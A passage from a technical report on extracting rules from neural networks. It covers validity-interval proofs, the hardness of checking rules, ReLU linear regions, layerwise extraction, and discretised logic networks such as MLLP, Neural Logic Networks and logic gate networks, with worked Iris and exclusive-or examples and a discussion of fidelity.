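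TREPAN needs only a model's outputs, so it is not limited to neural networks. Craven and Shavlik suggest applying it to nearest-neighbour classifiers, and Craven (1996) extended it to ensembles of networks in a doctoral thesis.

### Proving a rule with validity intervals

High fidelity on a sample does not exclude disagreement elsewhere. Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, developed a method that can prove that a rule holds for every possible input. It assumes that the rule is false and looks for a contradiction. The program gives each unit a validity interval, a range in which its output must lie. The rule's conditions set the intervals of the inputs, and the opposite of its conclusion sets the interval of the output. The program then narrows the intervals in both directions:

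- Forward, it calculates the smallest and largest weighted sum that each unit can receive from the layer below.
- Backward, it removes the outputs of the lower layer that are incompatible with the intervals above.

Both calculations use linear programming, a standard way to maximize or minimize a sum under linear constraints. If an interval becomes empty, no input can violate the rule.

For example, the hidden units of the earlier network with rounded corners output σ(x₁) and σ(x₂) with β = 1, and its output unit is active when these add up to more than 1.5. When the conditions of the rule "IF x₁ ≥ 2 AND x₂ ≥ 2 THEN active" hold, each hidden output lies between 0.88 and 1, so the sum is at least 1.76. An inactive output unit would need a sum of at most 1.5, and this contradiction proves the rule.

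For the rule "IF x₁ ≥ 0.5 AND x₂ ≥ 0.5 THEN active", the sum can be as low as 1.24. If the unit is inactive, the backward step limits σ(x₁) to at most 1.5 − 0.62 = 0.88, and so x₁ to values below 1.97, but no interval becomes empty. The proof therefore fails, which is correct because the unit is inactive at (0.5, 0.5). The method uses the exact outputs of soft units and does not assume that they are binary.

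It can, however, fail to prove a correct rule. Thrun explains that it is too cautious because it analyses each layer of weights separately. For example, the output of an L-unit, σ(x − b) − σ(x − b′), is never negative, since b is smaller than b′. But if x is unrestricted, each neuron's output can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the intervals do not record that both neurons receive the same x, so they allow a difference of −1. Dividing the range of x into pieces shorter than b′ − b solves the problem. For the versicolor interval from 2.9 to 4.95 cm, three equal pieces are enough to cover all petal lengths from 1.0 to 6.9 cm.

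Thrun's method can also find rules. It starts from a single example, whose exact values form a trivial rule, and enlarges the intervals step by step as long as it can prove the result. He applied this to a network that predicts the position of a robot arm, in order to find out which joint angles keep the arm from hitting the table. One rule needed only two conditions, upper limits of 90.5° and 27.3° on two of the joints, and covered 17.1% of all configurations. Complete coverage proved much harder:

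| Number of rules | Share of configurations covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

Thrun also writes that 11 rules are enough for more than half, which contradicts these figures. Either way, a few large boxes are enough far from the border between safe and unsafe positions, but the border is curved, so boxes must get smaller and smaller the closer they are to it. Thrun doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into rules that are both accurate and compact.

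### How hard checking is

Researchers have studied the computational complexity of extraction for decades, including Golea (1996) in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that even checking a given rule is hard. Thrun had already tried to verify extracted rules, though Wurm believes nobody had. Wurm's proof explains why a method like Thrun's cannot be both fast and complete in general.

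It concerns networks of ReLU units, which are common in deep learning. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum I if this is positive and 0 otherwise:

ReLU(I) = max(0, I)

Wurm shows how to turn a logical formula into such a network. The formula joins clauses by AND, and each clause joins three conditions by OR, for example "a OR NOT b OR c". The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, a few units that calculate whether each clause is true, and an output that reaches 1 only if all the clauses are true. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no choice of truth values satisfies the formula. A fast method for checking rules could therefore also recognise unsatisfiable formulas quickly. Nobody has found a fast method that works for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

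Such a problem is called co-NP-complete. A single counterexample is a short disproof of a false rule, but a true rule may have no comparably short proof. This result is about the worst case. Many practical networks may be much easier to check, and a rule for a network with a handful of connections is easy to check.

The problem remains when the weights are discrete. Wurm proves the same result for Boolean networks, which have step functions and weights of 0, +1 and −1. In his shortest proof, the network is arbitrary and all the difficulty comes from a complicated rule, so the proof shows little about simple rules. But even a rule as simple as "this output is never active" can be hard to check, because Boolean networks can represent any logical formula compactly. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (2021) proves that a related problem is hard for Boolean perceptrons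 and binarised networks: finding the smallest set of an object's features that is enough for a positive classification. Pruning therefore matters for checking a network in MLP2LN's form as well as for reading it.

### The linear regions of a ReLU network

ReLU networks, unlike networks with S-shaped functions, can be described exactly by a finite number of linear conditions. Each unit is either on and passes its weighted sum along, or off and outputs zero. For any given pattern of on and off units, the whole network is a single linear formula, and the inputs that produce that pattern form a region with flat sides.

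Suppose a small network for recognising virginica has two hidden units

h₁ = max(0, x₃ − 4.5) and h₂ = max(0, x₄ − 1.5)

and predicts virginica when h₁ + 5h₂ − 0.8 is positive. There are four patterns:

| Units on | Region | Network's formula | Virginica when |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | x₃ ≤ 4.5, x₄ ≤ 1.5 | −0.8 | never |
| h₁ | x₃ > 4.5, x₄ ≤ 1.5 | x₃ − 5.3 | x₃ > 5.3 |
| h₂ | x₃ ≤ 4.5, x₄ > 1.5 | 5x₄ − 8.3 | x₄ > 1.66 |
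| both | x₃ > 4.5, x₄ > 1.5 | x₃ + 5x₄ − 12.8 | x₃ + 5x₄ > 12.8 |

The last three rows are an exact set of rules for the network, including one rule with an oblique border. They correctly classify all six flowers in the table at the start of this report.

The number of regions grows quickly. With N hidden units in one layer and d inputs, each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, and these can divide the input space into at most

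1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 + … + N! / (d!(N − d)!)

regions. For the four Iris measurements, ten hidden units allow up to 386 regions, twenty allow 6,196 and a hundred allow about 4.1 million. In the full description, each region has up to N inequalities that define it and one more that gives the class. Further layers can divide the regions again. Not all of these pieces matter, since the network may give the same class throughout many neighbouring regions. The 150 flowers can lie in at most 150 of them, and the remaining regions describe the network's answers for flowers that nobody has measured. An exact description has to include them, whereas a description of the data can leave them out.

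Wurm shows that no finite set of interval, oblique or M-of-N rules can completely determine the numerical output of a ReLU network, unless the network's function is constant. Wherever the output rises or falls steadily, one can shift it slightly within a small enough region without violating any rule. Exact rules for classes are still possible, as with the virginica network, because its class depends only on whether the output is above zero.

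### From layer to layer in deep networks

*Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) reviewed the existing methods and found that most were for standard multilayer perceptrons. It suggested pedagogical methods for deep networks, because such methods can ignore the many hidden layers. DeepRED, which Jan Zilke, Eneldo Loza Mencía and Frederik Janssen presented the same year, is decompositional. It first grows decision trees that predict the network's answer from the outputs of the last hidden layer. These trees test conditions such as "the output of unit 3 is above 0.6". For each condition, DeepRED grows another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds, repeating this layer by layer down to the inputs. Finally, it substitutes the rules into each other and deletes those that are impossible or redundant. Soft units pose no special difficulty, because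 DeepRED sets thresholds for their outputs as it grows each tree.

The substitution can multiply the number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions on the last hidden layer, and each condition holds if either of two conjunctions of three conditions holds in the layer below. Substituting gives 2³ = 8 rules with nine conditions each. If the same is true one layer further down, each of these rules becomes 2⁹ = 512 rules, for a total of 4,096 rules with 27 conditions each before simplification.

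ECLAIRE, which Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, Zohreh Shams and Mateja Jamnik proposed in 2021, avoids this chain. It also learns rules that predict the network's answer from the outputs of each hidden layer. It then describes each condition in these rules in terms of the inputs, skipping the layers between. In the example, the substitution would stop at eight rules. Both methods learn their trees or rules from the outputs that the training examples produce, so their fidelity has to be measured, and a rule that fits every training example may still disagree with the network on other inputs.

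Keeping the hidden conditions as separate steps would avoid the multiplication. For example, the statement "an odd number of these eight inputs are true" takes 128 rules with eight conditions each when written directly in terms of the inputs. Building it from seven steps of the form "exactly one of a and b is true" takes only 14 rules with two conditions each. But the reader then has to understand what each intermediate condition means, and the hidden units of an ordinary network, unlike those in Towell and Shavlik's networks, have no names.

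*Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* tested rule extraction on image-recognition networks by searching each layer for the M-of-N rules that best balanced error and complexity. The search often found short, accurate rules for the final layer, which chooses the class, but often found none for units in the inner layers.

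## Later networks trained to become discrete logic

Most methods for ordinary networks look for rules after training. Since about 2020, several groups have instead trained networks as MLP2LN does, starting with continuous values that gradients can adjust and ending with discrete values that a person can read or a simple circuit can compute.

The conversion can change the network's answers. Suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 on two conditions, each coded as 1 if true and 0 if false, and a threshold of 0.9. One true condition gives a sum of 0.6 and two give 1.2, so the neuron computes AND. Rounding both weights to 1 raises the sums to 1 and 2. Both exceed the threshold, so the neuron now computes OR.

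The discretisation gap is the accuracy lost in this step:

gap = accuracy of the continuous network − accuracy of the discrete network

If a tenth of the objects satisfy exactly one condition, and AND was right for all of them, the gap is ten percentage points. The gap can also be negative, because rounding sometimes corrects errors by accident. A gap of zero does not imply high fidelity, because two networks that are each 90% accurate may disagree on up to a fifth of the objects.

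MLP2LN can avoid the error in this example because it keeps training the threshold while the weights approach 1, so the threshold can rise above 1 before rounding.

### Annealing, random rounding and straight-through gradients

Annealing starts with gentle functions and makes them steeper during training, as MLP2LN does with its slope β. Networks that choose among several options usually anneal the softmax function, which gives option i the share

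qᵢ = e^(θᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(θⱼ/τ)

Training adjusts the scores θ, and the temperature τ sets how evenly the options share the total. With two options, the first gets a share of 1/(1 + e^(−(θ₁ − θ₂)/τ)), which is the logistic function with 1/τ in place of β. For scores of 1 and 0.5, the first option gets 62% at τ = 1, 88% at τ = 0.25 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. Lowering the temperature therefore has the same benefit as raising the slope, and the same drawback, since the gradient vanishes as the shares approach 0 and 1.

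Random rounding temporarily rounds a random selection of weights while the rest of the network adjusts to them. In the example above, rounding one weight to 1 makes the neuron active when only that weight's condition is true. Training on the resulting errors raises the threshold. The rounded weights then return to their original values, and a different selection is rounded.

With the straight-through estimator, the network always computes its outputs from discrete values. A step function has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so backpropagation skips the rounding and applies the gradient to a continuous weight stored alongside each discrete one. Suppose the stored weight is 0.6, the gradient stays at 0.3 and the learning rate is 0.1. Each step lowers the stored weight by 0.03. After three steps it is 0.51, which still rounds to 1, and after the fourth it is 0.48, which rounds to 0.

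Rounding at the end then changes nothing, because training already used the discrete network. But the gradient is not the true derivative of the error. The error stays constant while the stored weight falls from 0.6 to 0.51, then jumps, possibly upwards, when the weight crosses 0.5.

### Multi-layer Logical Perceptrons and Concept Rule Sets

Zhuo Wang and colleagues introduced the Multi-layer Logical Perceptron (MLLP) in 2020, together with its discrete form, the Concept Rule Set (CRS). Despite the name, its neurons do not compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Layers of AND neurons alternate with layers of OR neurons, and all weights lie between 0 and 1. For inputs hⱼ and weights wⱼ, the outputs are

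AND: Π (1 − wⱼ(1 − hⱼ))

OR: 1 − Π (1 − wⱼhⱼ)

When a weight is 0, its factor equals 1 whatever the input, so the neuron ignores that input. If all weights and inputs are 0 or 1, the formulas give exact logic. After training, weights above 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0, which produces the CRS.

Intermediate weights can still make the network and the CRS disagree. Suppose an OR neuron joins the rules "*a* AND *b*" and "*a* AND *c*", with weights of 0.6 on *b* and *c* and 1 everywhere else. For an object that satisfies only *a*, each AND neuron outputs 0.4. The OR neuron outputs 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the network accepts the object. Rounding 0.6 to 1 reduces both AND outputs to 0, so the CRS rejects it. Rounding can also cause the opposite error. An AND neuron with three weights of 0.4 outputs only 0.22 when all three inputs are false, but rounding the weights to 0 deletes all three conditions,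 so the neuron is always true.

Wang and colleagues use random binarisation, their form of random rounding, to reduce the gap. Each weight takes its rounded value with probability P, and the set of rounded weights typically changes after every epoch.

The products also make gradients small from the start of training, whereas in MLP2LN they vanish only once the slopes are steep. Connect-4 positions, a common test for these networks, have 126 true-or-false inputs, of which 84 are false. With initial weights spread evenly between 0 and 0.1, an AND neuron in the first layer outputs 0.95⁸⁴ on average, or about 0.013. Each weight's gradient contains the product of all the other factors, so it is about equally small.

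### L0 regularisation and random binarisation compared

Bergamin and colleagues tested whether a penalty on the number of connections could replace random binarisation. Their L0 regularisation multiplies the weights by gates that can be open, closed or partly open. During training, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each gate and calculates

s = σ((ln u − ln(1 − u) + ln α) / τ)

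z = min(1, max(0, s(ζ − γ) + γ))

where σ is the logistic function with a slope of 1, z is the gate's value, α is trainable and τ is 2/3. The constants γ and ζ lie slightly below 0 and slightly above 1. Without this stretching, a gate could come close to 0 but never reach it. The probability that a gate is not completely closed is

σ(ln α − τ ln(−γ/ζ))

If the stretched range runs from −0.1 to 1.1, the probability that a gate is not closed is 83% for ln α = 0 and 20% for ln α = −3. The penalty is λ times the expected number of weights whose gates are not closed. It changes smoothly with α, so gradient descent can close a gate.

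Each gate controls one input of a layer, so closing it removes that input from every rule in the layer. MLP2LN's weight decay can instead remove a condition from one rule and keep it in another.

The comparison uses the F1 score, which for one class is

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false alarms + misses)

Bergamin and colleagues average it over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. They measure complexity as the total number of inputs to all AND and OR neurons. For each dataset, they report the best network from five-fold cross-validation. The baseline networks have no L0 penalty and use the random binarisation rate P that worked best.

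| Data | Objects | Baseline P | F1, baseline | F1, L0 | Complexity, baseline | Complexity, L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (incomes) | 32,561 | 0.5 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 485 | 273 |
| Bank marketing | 45,211 | 0 | 71.8% | 73.1% | 516 | 610 |
| Connect-4 | 67,557 | 0.9 | 58.6% | 58.0% | 7,687 | 2,303 |
| Letter recognition | 20,000 | 0.9 | 81.0% | 65.5% | 7,335 | 1,779 |
| Magic (telescope data) | 19,020 | 0 | 79.5% | 79.4% | 921 | 894 |
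| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 43 | 43 |
| Wine | 178 | 0 | 93.2% | 90.6% | 40 | 34 |

On connect-4, the L0 penalty reduces complexity by 70% with little loss of accuracy. On letter recognition, it removes too much, and F1 falls by more than 15 points. Bergamin and colleagues suggest a weaker penalty for such cases but leave the tuning to future work.

The table is weak evidence about which technique closes the gap better. In four of the seven datasets, the best baseline has P = 0, so it does not use random binarisation. The selected networks also differ in size. For connect-4 and letter recognition, the baseline has three hidden layers of 256 neurons and the L0 network has one. This difference may account for part of the drop in complexity.

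In their more detailed connect-4 experiments, increasing P made the continuous network less accurate. It had little effect on shallow discrete networks and a larger effect on deep ones. Random binarisation can therefore narrow the gap between the continuous and discrete networks partly by making the continuous network worse, so the gap is informative only alongside the discrete network's accuracy. Combining the L0 penalty with P = 0.9 made the largest network's rules about an eighth as long but slightly less accurate.

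In an earlier workshop paper, *Integrating L0 regularization into Multi-layer Logical Perceptron for Interpretable Classification* (2024), Jaimovitch-López, Bergamin and colleagues covered only connect-4 and concluded that the penalty reduces complexity without affecting performance. The later result on letter recognition shows that this does not hold in general.

The mushroom data allow a rough comparison with C-MLP2LN, which needed four rules with nine conditions. Bergamin and colleagues show one baseline example, with seven rules and 19 conditions for poisonous mushrooms, and one L0 example, with seven rules and 12 conditions. Both include the green spore print, which C-MLP2LN also found. An MLLP has no negation of its own, so it cannot easily express that the smell is "not almond, anise or none" and lists the bad smells separately.

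### Neural Logic Networks

Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification*, extended this type of network with negative weights. A weight between 0 and 1 is the estimated probability that a rule requires a condition. A negative weight is the probability, with its sign reversed, that the rule requires the condition to be false. An AND neuron computes

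c = a · Π (1 − wⱼ(1 − hⱼ)) · Π (1 − |wⱼ|hⱼ)

where the first product covers the positive weights and the second the negative ones. The bias *a* is the probability that the conclusion holds when all the visible conditions do, since the data may lack relevant information.

One of their examples has weights of 0.80 on "ball", −0.65 on "green" and 0.15 on "heavy". With *a* = 1, the output is 0.85 for a light ball that is not green and 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.30 for a light green ball. Rounding the weights to 1, −1 and 0 changes these outputs to 1 and 0, and the rule becomes "ball AND NOT green".

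For continuous measurements, the network uses logistic functions whose borders and sharpness it learns, and it combines them into intervals much as an L-unit does. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours short rules. After training, the conversion has four steps:

1. Round the weights one at a time to 0, +1 or −1, according to their effect on the training loss.
2. Briefly retrain the biases, the borders and their sharpness.
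3. Delete every weight whose removal does not increase the loss, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Recalculate the biases from the objects that each rule covers, and delete redundant rules.

Unlike simple thresholding, step 1 accounts for the weights already rounded. It is slow because each weight requires new passes through the training data.

Perreault and colleagues compared the method with the Rule-based Representation Learner (RRL), a later network by Wang and colleagues. RRL uses gradient grafting, a relative of the straight-through estimator. Gradient grafting measures the error on the discrete network's output and passes it back through the continuous network. The next table gives cross-validated F1 scores and the average number of rules.

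| Data | F1, Neural Logic Network | Rules | F1, RRL | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 100% | 8 | 100% | 314 |
| Chess endgames | 99.3% | 9 | 99.5% | 462 |
| Monk 2 | 79.2% | 19 | 95.3% | 101 |
| Kidney disease | 98.1% | 7 | 98.9% | 35 |
| Adult | 65.4% | 69 | 80.3% | 2,855 |

When trained to tell whether × has won at tic-tac-toe, the Neural Logic Network learned exactly eight rules, one for each row, column and diagonal. RRL was also perfectly accurate, but it missed two of these eight rules on average and had hundreds of others.

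The network has no thresholds, so it cannot count true conditions as an MLP2LN neuron can. It therefore needs 15 separate rules for the Monk 2 problem, and it recovered just over half of them.

Soft borders can leave redundant rules, as the kidney data show. Perreault and colleagues merged five networks and simplified the result to 11 rules, which classified all 400 patients correctly, although four of the rules were enough. They explain that soft borders keep a rule's output below 1, so overlapping rules reduce the squared error. For example, two rules that each output 0.7 combine to 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. With step functions, the second rule would add nothing and pruning could delete it. This is a reason to make the slopes steep before the final pruning, whereas MLP2LN does most of its pruning while they are still gentle.

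### A rule network with discrete values from the start

In *Interpretable Classification via a Rule Network with Selective Logical Operators*, Wei and Zhu (2024) rely entirely on the straight-through estimator. Their network, RNS, codes true as +1 and false as −1 and uses only the signs of the weights in its logical layers. One sign determines whether a neuron is an AND or an OR, another whether a connection exists, and a third whether an input is negated. Neurons in the first logical layer can feed only neurons of the opposite type in the second, which reduces the number of possible connections.

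An AND neuron outputs the minimum of its inputs and an OR neuron the maximum. All inputs that share this value receive equal parts of the gradient. If two of an AND neuron's four inputs are false, each of those two receives half of the gradient. If the neuron instead multiplied inputs coded as 0 and 1, no input would receive any gradient, because the derivative with respect to each input would contain at least one factor of zero. Using the minimum therefore avoids one cause of vanishing gradients in the MLLP.

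The logical layers have no discretisation gap, but the final layer uses continuous weights to add up points for each class. In Wei and Zhu's loan example, a rejection rule is false and an approval rule is true, so approval scores −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4 and rejection scores −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6. Even a false rule contributes points, and a reader has to combine the rules by arithmetic.

In a controlled test, Wei and Zhu generated 50,000 examples from each of four known rules. RNS recovered all four rules, and RRL recovered none. The test is easy, however, because its three true-or-false variables have only eight combinations.

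On 13 public datasets, RNS has the best average F1 score, 0.857 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.851 for RRL and 0.795 for the CRS. The comparison needs caution. Nine of the 25 competing methods have the same score on banknotes as on tic-tac-toe. Three of them score 100% on both, but the other six, including the CRS, have scores below 100% that match to two decimal places, which is implausible for unrelated data and probably a copying error. The CRS also scores higher than it did when Bergamin and colleagues trained it themselves, with 81.0% rather than 76.8% on the adult data and about 66% rather than 58.6% on connect-4.

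Wei and Zhu's scores also cast doubt on part of Perreault and colleagues' comparison. Both groups report about 80% for RRL on the adult data. But for XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, Wei and Zhu report 80.6% and Perreault and colleagues report 70.5%. The XGBoost scores probably differ because Perreault and colleagues averaged F1 over both classes for RRL but used only one class for the other methods. If so, RRL's lead on these data is much smaller than 15 points.

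### Differentiable logic gate networks

Felix Petersen and colleagues introduced differentiable logic gate networks in 2022 to classify images quickly on simple hardware. Each neuron receives two inputs, usually chosen at random before training, and learns which logic gate to apply to them. There are 16 possible gates, because each of the four input combinations can give 0 or 1. During training, each gate has a continuous version, such as *ab* for AND and *a* + *b* − *ab* for OR. The neuron outputs a weighted average of all 16 versions, with weights set by a softmax over learned parameters. After training, it keeps only the gate with the largest weight.

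For example, a gate weighted 60% AND and 40% OR outputs 0.4 for the inputs 1 and 0 during training, but 0 afterwards. Such differences can accumulate from layer to layer.

In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their standard network has 12 layers of 256,000 neurons. Conversion lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, and the gap was larger in deeper networks. After training, almost half of the neurons still weighted the 16 gates nearly as evenly as untrained neurons do.

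Their remedy combines random choice with the straight-through estimator. For each gate, the program adds −ln(−ln u) to the logarithm of its share, where u is a new random number between 0 and 1, and then uses the gate with the highest total. This added term, called Gumbel noise, makes the probability of choosing each gate equal to its share, so a gate with a 40% share is active in 40% of the passes. In random binarisation, by contrast, a weight of 0.4 always rounds to 0. The backward pass uses the smooth softmax.

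The noise reduced the gap by 98%, left practically no undecided neurons and let the network reach the older method's best accuracy 4.5 times faster. Noise alone narrowed the gap, and adding discrete forward passes narrowed it further but slowed training somewhat. Between τ = 0.25 and τ = 1, the temperature affected speed more than final accuracy. The network came within 1% of its best accuracy after 440,000 steps at τ = 0.25 and 918,000 at τ = 1, and its best accuracies were 57.3% and 57.8% respectively. At τ = 2, the best accuracy was only 49.0%.

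Yousefi and colleagues attribute the improvement to flatter minima, where small changes in the parameters, including rounding, affect the loss less. They show that the noise adds approximately π²/(12τ²) times the total curvature to the loss. This approximation leaves out terms of order 1/τ³, which is ten times as large as 1/τ² at a temperature of τ = 0.1. The formula is therefore least reliable at low temperatures, where the predicted effect is strongest.

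The resulting network is discrete but hardly readable, since it contains about three million gates. Removing the discretisation gap makes a network efficient to run, but the network must be pruned to become small enough to read.

### When the nearest discrete network is not the best

Closing the gap does not guarantee a good discrete network. In *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Gerlach (2026) distinguishes this gap from the discrete optimality gap, the difference in error between the converted network and the best possible discrete one. He proves that this second gap can remain even if the continuous network is the best possible one and every neuron has almost all its probability on a single gate.

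For example, suppose 37% of all objects belong to a class and the inputs contain no information about which ones. To minimise the squared error, a network should always output 0.37. It can do this by combining 100 neurons with AND, each giving 99% weight to the gate "always true" and 1% to "always false", because 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. If each neuron then keeps only its most likely gate, the network always outputs 1 and is wrong for 63% of the objects, while always outputting 0 would be wrong for only 37%.

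Gerlach therefore estimates how each conversion would affect the loss. If a neuron outputs *a* and its gate k alone would output *a*ₖ, the estimate is

S(k) = average of (∂loss/∂a) · (aₖ − a)

Backpropagation already supplies the derivative, so the estimate takes little extra computation. The program checks each neuron's most likely gate at regular intervals and fixes it once a running average of S has stayed negative for several checks. The rest of the network can then adapt to the fixed gate.

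Gerlach tested the estimate on two kinds of convolutional networks with CIFAR-10. For the most likely gate, it predicted the measured change in loss well, including whether the loss would rise or fall, and generally better than the neuron's certainty did. But choosing the gate with the lowest S often increased the loss. The estimate is a linear approximation, so it works best when the new gate's output is close to the current one.

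MLP2LN also uses a local criterion for rounding, which requires every weight to be within 0.05 of an integer. Pruning makes this much safer because it leaves each neuron with few inputs. Rounding the weights on n true-or-false inputs changes a neuron's sum by at most 0.05n, so with fewer than ten inputs and a threshold halfway between two whole numbers, the neuron's output cannot change. This guarantee would not hold for a neuron with a hundred connections.

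### Parallels with MLP2LN

The later methods share parts of MLP2LN's procedure, but none combines them in the same way:

| Method | Counterpart of the rising slope | Pruning | Counterpart of lifting the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLLP | none, random binarisation instead | very weak squared decay, or L0 gates | none |
| Neural Logic Network | learned sharpness, for measurements only | absolute-value penalty, then deletion | retraining with fixed weights |
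| RNS | none, steps from the start | squared decay | none |
| Logic gate network | falling temperature in some versions | none | none, though some versions fix gates early |

The Neural Logic Network is the closest to MLP2LN. Once its weights are fixed, the penalty on them can no longer affect the fit, and the borders can adjust freely. MLP2LN removes its weight decay earlier, while the weights can still change. L0 regularisation has less need for a stage without the penalty, because it penalises the presence of a connection rather than its size. Fixing some gates while others continue to train also resembles C-MLP2LN, which freezes each finished neuron before adding the next.

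These similarities do not show that the later work was derived from the Toruń group's. Jaimovitch-López and colleagues cite 18 works, none of them by that group. Perreault and colleagues trace their AND and OR neurons to fuzzy networks that Witold Pedrycz and Kaoru Hirota described in 1993 and 1994. They also mention Towell and Shavlik's networks, but state that nobody could extract the knowledge again after training. The MofN algorithm had done so in 1993.

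## What extracted rules show about the inside of a network

The rule "a petal shorter than 2.55 cm means setosa" can express three claims. As a claim about the data, it means setosas have short petals and other irises do not. As a claim about a network's answers, it means the network outputs setosa exactly when the petal is short. As a claim about the computation, it means some part of the network compares petal length with 2.55 cm and the answer depends on this comparison. Accuracy tests the claim about the data and fidelity tests the claim about the answers, but neither tests the claim about the computation.

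A rule can fit the data and still misdescribe the network. The hand-made neuron in the first section classifies a flower as virginica when its petal length and width add up to more than 6.5 cm. The rule "petal width above 1.66 cm" separates the versicolors and virginicas in the table of six flowers without error. The last virginica, with a petal 4.5 cm long and 1.7 cm wide, satisfies this rule, but its sum of 6.2 cm is below the neuron's threshold, so the neuron misclassifies it.

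A rule can also match all of a network's answers on the data while using an input that the network ignores. In the Iris data, setosa petals are at most 0.6 cm wide, and the petals of all other flowers are wider. A network that tests only whether petal width is below 0.65 cm therefore gives the same answers as the petal-length rule on all 150 flowers, so the rule has 100% fidelity. Methods such as TREPAN have an advantage here because they query the network on artificial examples, which can include flowers with short, wide petals that reveal the difference.

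### How far accurate rules can disagree with a network

The error rates of the rules and the network limit how often the two can disagree. Let a be the share of cases that only the rules get wrong, b the share that only the network gets wrong, and c the share that both get wrong. The error rates are then

e_R = a + c for the rules and e_N = b + c for the network

The rules and the network disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. When both are wrong, they disagree only if they give different wrong answers, which takes at least three classes. The disagreement D therefore lies between a + b and a + b + c. Since a + b is at least |a − b|, which equals |e_R − e_N|, and a + b + c is at most a + b + 2c, which equals e_R + e_N,

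|e_R − e_N| ≤ D ≤ e_R + e_N

Rules that are more accurate than a network cannot reproduce it perfectly. Suppose the rules have an error rate of 0.6% and the network has one of 1.5%. They disagree on at least 0.9% of cases, if the network makes every mistake that the rules make, and on at most 2.1%, if the two are never wrong about the same case. The fidelity therefore lies between 97.9% and 99.1%.

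These rates are close to those on the hypothyroid test set, where the adjusted rules made 22 errors and a standard perceptron made about 51. The rules and the perceptron therefore disagree on between 29 and 73 patients. The rules were not derived from that perceptron, but their fidelity to it would be at least 97.9%, so high fidelity between two accurate classifiers is not evidence that one explains the other.

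The same figures show that the rules can reproduce at most two in five of the network's mistakes, since the rules are wrong in only 0.6% of cases and the network in 1.5%. Someone investigating a wrong diagnosis would need an explanation for the remaining mistakes, which the rules can't provide, so it makes sense to report fidelity separately for the network's errors, as Towell and Shavlik did.

### Two hidden layers for exclusive-or

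Extracted rules can agree with a network on every possible input without showing how the network computes its answers. Exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of *a* and *b* is true, has only four possible inputs. Network A, the earlier example of a general rule with an exception, computes it by subtracting the output of an "*a* AND *b*" unit from that of an "*a* OR *b*" unit. Network B computes it by adding the outputs of two hidden units, one for "*a* AND NOT *b*" and one for "*b* AND NOT *a*".

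| *a* | *b* | A: OR unit | A: AND unit | B: *a* AND NOT *b* | B: *b* AND NOT *a* | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All the weights are +1 or −1, so MLP2LN could produce either network. The rule "exactly one of *a* and *b* is true" has perfect accuracy and fidelity for both, but it doesn't identify the hidden units, which matter when something inside the network changes. If a fault holds network A's OR unit at 0, the network never outputs 1, whereas network B with its first unit held at 0 still outputs 1 when only *b* is true.

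With two hidden step units and a step output unit, these two designs are the only ones, apart from swapping the meaning of "on" and "off" in a hidden unit. The four inputs form the corners of a square, and exclusive-or changes its value along all four sides. A step unit changes along two sides at most, so the hidden units have to divide the sides between them. Each can isolate one of two opposite corners, as in networks A and B. They could also pass on *a* and *b* unchanged, but then the output unit would have to compute exclusive-or by itself, which no single step unit can do. Larger networks allow many more designs.

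### When the network is the rule set

The strongest argument for MLP2LN is that its rules match the network's computation. Once the slopes are steep and the rule weights are integers, each hidden unit performs a logical operation on named conditions, and the output unit adds or subtracts the results. A unit-by-unit list of these operations is a complete description of the network.

Such a description distinguishes network A ("*a* OR *b*, except when *a* AND *b*") from network B ("*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*"). Its fidelity is 100% by construction, even for unmeasured flowers, and a reader can work out the effect of any fault by hand. No method for ordinary trained networks provides all of this.

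The argument holds only if the rules translate the network completely and literally. The group's 2001 paper left out one of the nine combinations that activate its setosa neuron, so even a small logical network can differ from its printed rules. A simplified rule such as "exactly one of *a* and *b*" also discards information about the circuit. If the user adjusts the thresholds in the rules without the network, the two differ until the user copies the new values back into the L-units.

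### The original network and the transformed one

A critic can accept all of this and still object that the rules describe the transformed network, not the original. Duch and colleagues recommend MLP2LN for networks that are already trained, but they describe the result only as a logical network "performing similar functions". They report the accuracy of their rules but do not measure how closely the rules match an earlier network's outputs.

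The cost function has no term that keeps the final network similar to the original. During the later stages, the error still compares the output F with the correct class y, not with the network's earlier answers. If the original misclassified a flower because it gave some weight to sepal length, retraining can remove both the mistake and its cause. In the Iris run, for example, the final network no longer used either sepal measurement. The extracted rules describe the final network exactly, but they cannot show whether the network relied on sepal measurements before pruning.

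One remedy would be to replace the correct classes with the original network's outputs before simplifying it, as TREPAN does when it grows a tree. Retraining would then preserve the original's answers, including its mistakes. But it would preserve only the answers, so network A could still turn into network B without any increase in the error. A more direct check would be to keep a copy of the original, compare its answers with the simplified network's after every stage, and test whether the same inputs matter to both.

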